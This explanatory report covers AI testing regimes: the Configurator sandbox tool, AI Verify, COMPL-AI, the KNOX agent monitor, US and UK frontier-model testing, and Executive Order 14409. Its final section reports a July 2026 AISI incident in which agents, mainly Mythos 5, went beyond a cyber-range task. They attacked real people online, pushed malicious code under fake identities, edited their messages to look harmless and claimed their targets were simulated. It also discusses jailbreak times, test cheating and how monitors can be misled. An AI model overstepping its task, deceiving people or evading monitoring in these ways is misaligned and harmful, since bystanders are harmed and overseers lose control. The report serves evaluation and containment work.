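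The Configurator has a catalogue of tests and control checklists. A technical tester chooses from it in consultation with the company, and the authority can require a minimum set. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a conflict of interest, because a company can make its product look good by omitting tests, without falsifying anything. The software lists the selected tests in the final report so that the authority can see what went untested. This helps an experienced authority, but one that has never examined hiring software may not notice a gap, so a required minimum set gives better protection.

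The catalogue had 10 fully integrated tools when the paper appeared. Some test language models for properties such as bias, performance in several languages and resistance to manipulation. Others test conventional machine learning models, for example by checking whether new data have drifted from the training data. The project team maintains and checks all 10 tools. It plans to admit outside tools, some with a verification badge and some without, but it has not decided who should confirm that a tool measures what a given article of the AI Act requires.

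### Running the tests and keeping the record

One tool may report a percentage and another a pass or fail, while a checklist may produce a written judgement. The Configurator converts these results to a shared data model, a fixed scheme that stores each result with its context, such as the dataset, the settings and the system tested. If several countries used it, the AI Office could find and compare all their bias results for hiring software. Readers would still need to check the context because the tests would vary in quality. For example, a bias result from real applications deserves more trust than one from invented applications.

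A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed the record. The log reduces each entry to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one character. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code represents the whole log. An authority that received this code on the day of the test can recompute it from the log months later, and if the two codes differ, someone has altered an entry. The method cannot detect a result that was false from the start, or bad runs that a company made before it switched the log on. It also works only if the authority keeps its own copy of the code.

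A Finnish project shows how easily such records go wrong. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared platform the team built for AI experiments, with permissions, approvals and logs. The team interviewed senior technical staff at three companies and concluded that people trusted the platform more for its records and visible approvals than for the power of its AI models. But the development and deployed versions kept different kinds of log, and the team had to reconcile them. The simple database had trouble when several users wrote to it at once. Approval of computing power was simulated, with no real machines behind it, so it tested the procedure but not whether the platform could enforce a refusal.

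Waseem and colleagues mainly advise putting permission checks and logging in the central part of the software that handles every request. If checks are written separately for each feature, a feature will eventually be missing one. When they tried forbidden actions, such as opening another organisation's files, the platform refused them, but most of the software had no automated tests to confirm that it would still refuse them after an update. They also stress that, without a supervising authority, their platform is not a regulatory sandbox.

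At the end, the Configurator generates a report with sections for different readers, such as lawyers and engineers. The authority can append it to the exit report, which supports a later conformity assessment but does not replace it. The authority still has to decide what the results justify. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for this: a claim that a system is fit for deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Its example is a robot that passes many simulated tests and then grips a real object unsafely. The simulation idealised how the robot's gripper gives under pressure, so more simulated tests would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, if nobody tested the hiring software on older applicants, a precise measurement of how it treats women, even with a perfect log, cannot support the claim that it does not discriminate.

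### Eleven requirements and one pilot

Buscemi and colleagues derived 11 requirements for this kind of software from the AI Act, consultations with authorities and EU testing bodies, and their own work as testers. The requirements serve four purposes, and the pilot tested only some of them.

| Purpose | Requirements | What the pilot exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the tests to the product | Tests that users can combine freely; results from outside tools; plug-ins for new tests | Import of results from two tests |
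| Protect the company's secrets | Operation on the company's own machines; different access rights for each party; protection against attackers | Neither operation on the company's machines nor access rights |
| Make the results understandable | Displays for different experts; automatic reports | Both, in part |
| Let others check the results | Open-source code; a tamper-evident log; a shared data model | The shared data model, but no log |

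The first two purposes conflict with the last. A hospital may forbid patient data to leave its own computers, while the authority wants evidence the hospital could not have altered. Buscemi and colleagues therefore want the software to produce the same records wherever it runs. The pilot did not test whether it does.

The pilot took place under EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates trial sandboxes, and EUSAIR played the role of the authority. An Italian start-up brought an assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, the documents in which they analyse how a project might harm people's privacy. Users converse with the assistant in English, French or Italian. LIST supplied the technical tester, and EUSAIR supplied legal experts.

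The tester used StrongReject, a public benchmark that measures whether a language model resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, and a second test that the team wrote for the occasion. The second test compared how well the assistant completed an assessment with different underlying models and in different languages. Buscemi and colleagues report that "a non-trivial proportion" of the StrongReject attempts succeeded against the assistant. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant resisted better in a second run. The report on the tests became an appendix to EUSAIR's exit report.

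The pilot found a weakness before launch, and the company reduced it. Buscemi and colleagues give no figures, so it is unclear by how much. The second run also reused the same benchmark, and safeguards written in response to a known set of attacks may work less well against new ones. An authority could keep some of the attacks secret until the repeat test.

The pilot is weaker evidence for the Configurator than for testing in general. The tester ran both tests outside the software and imported the results afterwards. Nobody used the questionnaire, the part that runs tests, or the log, so the authority could not have used the system to verify that the imported results were genuine. The pilot did show that the database, display and reports could handle results from outside tools without changes to their code. This is useful because authorities will often receive test results from elsewhere,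 but it does not show whether the whole process works.

### AI Verify and COMPL-AI

Singapore's AI Verify relies more on documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles, such as safety and accountability. For each, it sets out the desired outcome, the process a company should follow and the evidence it should keep. Under transparency, for instance, a company should have a policy on how it informs consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The document proves that the company has a policy, but not that consumers understood the information.

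The accompanying software also runs technical tests, but according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, these cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, for models that work with images or tables of data. For the hiring software, they could compare how often suitable women and suitable men are wrongly rejected. The foundation has a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for language models. Companies test their own systems, which keeps their data and models private. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, the digital ministry's 2022 launch statement, says that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe. The foundation now has a programme to accredit outside testers, whose work should be more convincing than a company's own tests.

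Buscemi and colleagues rate AI Verify as the existing tool closest in purpose to their Configurator, but find no documented way for it to harmonise results from outside tools. Their rating may overstate this gap, since the AI Verify Foundation lets users install third-party plug-ins. They also scored each tool against requirements they wrote themselves, which was likely to favour the Configurator.

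*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the law instead, translating the AI Act's duties into technical requirements and matching these to existing benchmarks for language models. Buscemi and colleagues count 18 requirements and 27 benchmarks in the suite. When Guldimann and colleagues ran it on 12 models, the smaller ones generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all had trouble with fairness and diversity. Those models are now old, but the problems with the benchmarks are still instructive. Privacy tests were often too simple to give a clear result. The team found no suitable tool for "appropriate traceability and explainability", and no legal indication of how much would be enough. They also warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, so a good score does not prove compliance.

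Unlike a catalogue, a fixed suite applies the same tests to every model, so the scores are comparable and a company cannot drop tests it expects to fail. But a benchmark for language models is little help in judging whether a camera recognises pedestrians at night, and developers can train a model to do well on public questions. An authority could combine the two approaches by requiring a short common set of tests for each type of product and letting testers add others that the particular system needs.

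### Three readings of the same result

Even a sound result can mean different things to the people who have to act on it. In September 2026 Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, described how three groups approach the AI Act's obligations:

- Companies that develop AI know their systems but struggle to turn legal language into engineering tasks, and often do not know which test to use or how to interpret it. They tend to see compliance as a delay.
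- Technical experts see a practical problem of finding suitable tests, making them work together and combining the results by hand.
- Authorities know the law, but some have little or no technical expertise. The Act also leaves them to decide much of how a sandbox should work.

The same number can therefore lead to different conclusions. An accuracy of 99 percent may be fine for a security camera that sends alerts but would be unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians. With the hiring software, an engineer may regard an average gap of three places as a pass because the limit is five, while a lawyer may ask whether any consistent disadvantage for women is lawful. In the EUSAIR pilot, technical, legal and subject experts also interpreted the same results differently.

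Landa-Oregi and colleagues conclude that the groups lack a shared understanding rather than information, so more documents will not solve this. They propose the Configurator as common ground. Its first design was too technical for most non-technical people, so the team added the questionnaire, checklists and simpler ways to view results. The evidence is mostly informal and comes from conversations and demonstrations at conferences, a workshop with 60 participants, and the team's experience with clients, whose details it keeps confidential. Nobody has yet studied how the three groups use the tool in a working sandbox. The diagnosis is still plausible, and it suggests an easy precaution: before a test, the engineer and the lawyer can each write down what a given result would mean.

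### Proof without handing over the model

A regulator wants to know that the model in the test is the one the company will sell, and that it produced the reported answers. The surest way to check is for the regulator to test its own copy. But the model's weights may be the company's most valuable secret, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. If the company instead runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answers, the regulator has to trust that the company did not substitute a more cautious model for the test.

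Secure hardware lets a regulator confirm that a particular model ran without seeing its weights. Some processors can run software in a protected area whose memory is encrypted, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement containing a hash of the software it loaded. A regulator can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with the one for the approved version. Several authorities can check the same statement without trusting one another.

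Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a research prototype that applies this principle to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. KNOX first lists the actions that a user's request should require. A monitor in the protected area compares each of the agent's actions with the list, blocks any that do not match, and records the decision. The hardware then certifies the record of the whole run, which could show, for example, that an agent tried to email a patient's file to a stranger and that the monitor stopped it.

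The certification and checks added less than 1 percent to the running time, on top of a slowdown of less than 7 percent that other researchers have measured for the secure hardware itself. In the tests, KNOX blocked every action that departed from the list. It was less reliable when it used a language model to determine whether sharing personal data broke European or American privacy law. With one of the three agents tested, it let through about 18 percent of the unlawful disclosures.

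Duddu and colleagues used fairly small, publicly available models and simulated tools that returned placeholder answers, so they have not shown how KNOX performs with a large commercial model whose weights are secret. The hardware can also leak information through the timing of its operations, and the design assumes that no attacker can physically tamper with the machine. That assumption is hard to accept if the machine is on the premises of the company being tested, which has the strongest motive to tamper. An authority could reduce the risk by using a data centre that neither it nor the company controls.

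## How governments test frontier models before release

The medical scribe in Britain's Airlock did only one task, so its examiners knew what to measure. A frontier model can help with almost any task, and a government that wants to know how much it would help people who mean harm needs access before the model is released. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, does it in the United States. Neither is a regulator. They cannot order a company to hand over a model or block its launch, so they depend on what companies agree to show them.

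The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to submit their most advanced models to both institutes, McCann (2026) reported in *The New Standard*.

### What the evaluators receive

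Evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's own servers, so the weights stay with the company.

Evaluators also need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they learn that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model can give accurate instructions. A criminal may find wording that gets past the safeguard, and anyone who steals the model's weights can train it to stop refusing. Some developers therefore supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Evaluators use it to measure how dangerous the model's capabilities are, then try to get past the safeguards on the ordinary version to see how well they work.

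Evaluators can work faster when developers give them technical information. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse. It also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could look for weaknesses in the layers behind them. An outside attacker would have none of this, so a safeguard that AISI defeats in a day might delay a criminal for much longer. The access is still worth giving because evaluators have only a few weeks to find weaknesses that criminals can look for indefinitely.

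### What they test

The May agreements concern national security and large-scale public safety. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the institutes will assess safeguards as well as models. The two institutes' joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards.

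Cyber skills are the easiest to measure. Testers can use practice computers like those in Magpie's profile, and software can mark the results. Nobody outside the test is harmed as long as the computers stay isolated.

Evaluators cannot let anyone try to make a biological or chemical weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or trials in which novices attempt a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Suppose 20 novices work with the model and 20 without it, and 12 succeed with the model and 6 without. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval is 30 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) × 100, or roughly 1 to 59 points, so the effect could be negligible or very large. A larger trial would narrow the range, but laboratory trials are slow, and a company may not delay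 a launch to wait for one.

Tests of autonomy measure how long and complicated a task a model can finish without help. Evaluators are most interested in tasks that would make a model harder to control, such as copying itself to another computer. They also watch for behaviour nobody asked for, although a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Shortly before August 2026, AISI warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

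Testers can measure the strength of a safeguard by how long experts take to get past it. In a December 2025 report on frontier AI trends, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a method that reliably bypassed the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second. That is a large improvement, but 7 hours is still less than a working day. Once someone publishes such a method, others can copy it in minutes.

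### What the developer and the public get back

Test results are most useful to developers, who can act on them before launch. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of that computer and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed both flaws within one business day of the report.

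The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The agreements also did not include every frontier company. AllMind, an automated news service, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. Most of them have no detailed public report. The Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models it used for comparison, so it would not have helped a hospital choose between them.

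Institutes without legal powers have a reason to publish so little, since a company that expects bad publicity may stop volunteering its models. They could still release a short notice for each model, giving the date, the subjects tested and whether the developer fixed what the evaluators found, which would give attackers very little.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave intelligence and security agencies a larger part in this testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure in a single section:

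1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, in consultation with NIST and others.
2. The Director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still under development.
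3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last step is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power station, the operator can use it to find and repair them before attackers have the same tool.

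Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before release to the trusted partners, and public release comes later still. Breaking Defense (2026) incorrectly describes it as 30 days of access before publication. The order sets no minimum for the government's tests or the partners' head start, so a developer could allow three days for each and still comply.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI still covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control through its agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a model that breaks into computers without being told to is both a safety problem and a security problem.

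The order also rules out any interpretation that would authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) had already relayed a report of a voluntary scheme two weeks before the signing.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Gao reports that on 4 August officials went through the scheme with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and that some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

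Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the framework's contents. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected the reviews to resemble those already under way.

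It is also unclear who will take part. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to handing over its next model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute already tests many of the same models under its own agreements.

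More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies could prepare for rules their competitors had never seen. Start-ups can't sensibly decide whether to volunteer if they don't know what the government expects.

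Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights, while the developer of a closed model can still restrict it after launch. Officials may not want to burden American open developers while Chinese companies publish their models untested, and a voluntary American scheme would have little effect on the Chinese models. But an early test would still warn defenders, as the Kimi K3 assessment did. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

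### Classified or public thresholds

The law firm Cooley's analysis, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a developer can work out in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. But the threshold is a crude guide to danger, because a smaller model trained mainly to find software flaws could stay below it and be better at hacking than a larger one.

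A test of actual hacking is a better measure. Its questions should stay secret so that developers cannot train for them and criminals cannot use them to learn about unrepaired flaws. The government has less reason to hide the threshold, which it could describe in words, for example as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help.

Because the threshold is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA treats two similar models alike. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used, according to Gao. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) also reported their complaint that the administration's policy lacked clarity.

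### An intelligence agency or a civilian body

The NSA has staff with security clearances, secure computers and long experience of breaking into networks. It probably knows of software flaws that no civilian tester could use in an evaluation. It also has its own uses for a model that hacks well. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, so the NSA judges the danger of models that the national security community wants to use. This doesn't necessarily distort the score, but it could affect which flaws the government reports to software makers.

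The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. The federation, a policy research organisation, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what those organisations do.

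A defender of the order can reply that several agencies share the work of building the benchmark, that the director must consult others, and that a mistaken designation does little harm when participation is voluntary. An extra assessor would also take up part of a 30-day window. The federation accepts that there would be drawbacks but considers them manageable, since the research centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff.

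The proposal would improve the benchmark but solve only part of the problem. The centres take no money from AI developers, so they are independent of the companies, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A review by CAISI, or by AISI under a confidentiality agreement, would be more independent. However, every additional reviewer holds secrets that someone could steal, and the Congressional Research Service already warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target.

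### Before release or before internal use

A company can use its most capable model for months before selling access to it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and called this internal use a key source of both benefits and risks. The model may write the company's software, help train the next model, and have access to systems that no customer could reach. If it misbehaves during this period, a test timed to the launch comes too late. In July 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing broke into other organisations' systems.

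Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Executive Order 14409 addresses internal use only slightly. Developers may ask for a designation during development, but the period of government access is counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, so there is no such period for a model that is never released.

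Testing earlier is difficult in practice. A developer produces many versions of a model during training, and a result for one may not hold for the next. Government evaluators could not examine them all, and a company that had to wait for approval before every internal experiment would get little done, including on safety. Testing when internal use becomes risky would be more workable, for example before a company first lets a model change its own training software or act on the company's network without a person approving each step. The company would have to report honestly when it reached that point, since outsiders could not easily see it.

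Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, a policy paper published on 8 December 2026, comes close to this idea. It proposes graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research, with stronger safeguards as the systems become more autonomous and capable. Most of this research happens inside the companies that develop AI, so a rule that applied only at release would not cover it.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

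A voluntary scheme fails most obviously when a company declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that it could also miss dangerous models if it defines the models covered too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. A law could require participation, but that alone would not broaden the definition or lengthen the review.

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it is faster to set up than legislation. Officials completed the framework within 60 days of the order, while Congress was still debating bills, some of which would let the government block a model. Cooperation may also produce better evidence. Companies have volunteered helpful-only models and internal documents that a statute might not have covered, whereas a company compelled by law might hand over only the minimum. Voluntary rules are also easier to update as the technology changes than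 rules written into a statute.

The American scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. Gao reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. This system reduces some of the worry about refusals, but it gives companies the burden of regulation without its protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

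The leading developers disagree on what should replace it. According to Gao, Anthropic wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Google prefers a federally supervised, industry-backed body that would verify voluntary safety audits.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company will set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The board can still launch a model if an auditor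 finds the controls poor. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

Microsoft, which was not among the signers, now argues that this is not enough. In its paper, the company calls for compulsory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release, on top of the developers' own tests and assessments by qualified outsiders. It reasons that such models may have new capabilities whose risks are poorly understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that in the paper Microsoft also supports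 legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and a duty on cloud companies to know who their customers are.

Microsoft has an interest in compulsory testing because it can afford to comply, while the requirement could hold back smaller competitors. Limiting the requirement to the few models at the frontier addresses much of this concern, as long as the definition stays narrow. The proposal could also work against Microsoft's interests, since a rule for the most capable models would presumably cover open models, and in August the company belonged to an alliance that opposed early restrictions on them.

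Smith's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is less convincing, because a drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, while a frontier model has no single use and its developer may change it every few weeks. The case for compulsory tests is stronger than the case for a licence, and a government can require tests without requiring approval. Officials would have a legal right to the model, its helpful-only version and time to test them, and could publish results without fearing that the company would withdraw from the scheme. The developer could still launch the model unless another law stopped it.

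Compulsory testing would also require the government to have enough evaluators. With too few, every launch would be delayed, or a deadline would pass and the model would be released untested, as can happen with real-world trials in the EU. Smith urged the government to hire more people with expertise in AI safety, and a law that required the tests without funding those hires would mostly cause delays.

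## How a government test environment can fail, and how it is secured

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities can itself do harm. When the model's safeguards are switched off for a test, a public body may spend a few days running a more dangerous version than any customer can buy. In July 2026, during a test of this kind at the British institute AISI, AI agents tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test.

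### Four days in July

AISI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent receives a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it for many steps without help. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July exercise as routine. The institute carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one.

In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

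Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier messages to look harmless when someone challenged it. It also tried to trick people and automated coding tools into running harmful code. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

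The open-source project was unrelated to the exercise, but the agent seems to have mistaken it for part of the task, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). The diagram's timeline covers about 34 hours.

The first of these actions happened on a Saturday. On Tuesday morning the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious code and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms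 ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

So the response took an hour, but the activity had gone on for up to three days before anyone noticed.

AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, but a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to Willison's diagram. AISI acknowledges that some actions had such limited effects, and that several cases avoided harm only narrowly, because people were alert and not because of any technical barrier. If human reviewers caught such code 95% of the time, 14 independent attempts would be enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

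AISI published its account a week after the alert, which is fast for an organisation reporting its own failure. But it was slow to tell one of the developers. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 3 August, six days after the institute had stopped the runs. Other evaluators may have been testing the same model during that time, and a warning on the first day would have let OpenAI alert them.

### An open connection, not an escape

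No agent broke out of the test environment. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

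An agent consists of a model and the software that carries out its commands. The model usually runs on the developer's servers. When the model writes a command, the evaluator's software sends it to a separate machine, which executes it and returns the result. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* calls that machine's isolated environment the sandbox. The sandbox's settings determine what the command can reach.

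In July, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, which no agent tried to attack. But the agents could reach the public internet freely, which left systems outside the institute exposed. The setup was hardly a sandbox in the engineering sense. Willison found the missing network restrictions the most surprising part of the report, and thought that without them, attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising.

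In July the agents did not have to break out of their test environment, so stronger isolation of the virtual machines would have made no difference. AISI had already released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026, which tests whether agents can break out of such environments.

### Why it happened

The institute attributes the agents' behaviour partly to persistence. They were only trying to solve the challenge, and when the intended route failed, they kept looking for others. A mistake in the set-up made this worse, because some prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs an agent overstepped despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

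According to OpenAI, the prompts named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, needed such instructions. AISI had also not built live monitoring for the evaluation. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

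The institute already had reasons to reconsider. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite precautions. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its own researchers had shown that agents look for routes a test's designers did not intend. Because the agents had open internet access, some of those routes led to people unconnected to the test.

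Outside experts disagree about what to emphasise. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, points out that agents from several developers have used useful methods their operators had not authorised. Developers have a large financial incentive to prevent this and still cannot, so Hobbhahn suspects it is hard to fix.

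The counts give some support to each explanation. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. These differences suggest that the permissive set-up was not all that mattered. But the other five models may have lacked the skill to overstep, and with only 44 runs, their combined rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

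The runs were also not independent, so even these intervals are too narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that another company's agent had left in public, and might have stayed within bounds if it had run first. To estimate a rate for each model, evaluators need to remove whatever one run leaves behind before starting the next.

### What the agents believed

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they thought everything was a fictional exercise. If Mythos 5 mistook real people for characters in a test, clearer instructions might solve most of the problem.

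*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by putting the model in simulated copies of the original evaluation. As in July, its written reasoning often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

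These experiments make it less likely that an honest mistake is the full explanation. One limitation is that the replicas really were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was right, though for bad reasons. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is harder to explain away, although its answer to a question may not show what determined its behaviour during a long task.

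Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. A person or program monitoring an agent's reasoning might read that the target is fictional and let the attack continue. Ignoring the agent's explanation and checking the address the agent is contacting would be safer.

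AISI (2026) concludes more broadly that test environments must "prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". An evaluator who accepts this can decide how to contain the model without first determining what it believed.

### Realistic conditions and exposed bystanders

The institute had a sound reason for allowing internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands. Suppose an authority intervenes when a model completes at least 5 of 10 challenges. An offline test would miss a model that completes 2 challenges offline but 6 online.

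The drawback of the more realistic test is that it can involve anyone on the internet. The AI Act normally requires people to consent before they take part in a real-world trial, but the maintainer of the open-source project had no chance to refuse.

The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that experts recommend air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network. A complete air gap is difficult for a government institute because the model usually stays on the developer's servers and its commands have to reach the test machines. The institute could keep one narrow channel for the model's text and cut every other connection to the machines that execute the commands.

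The agents would then need another source of tools. Evaluators can put copies of common tools on a server inside the range, or allow connections to a list of approved addresses. Such a list alone is rather crude, because a website that hosts useful software may also host real people's projects. Finer controls could let an agent download a file from the site but stop it from opening an account or posting a message.

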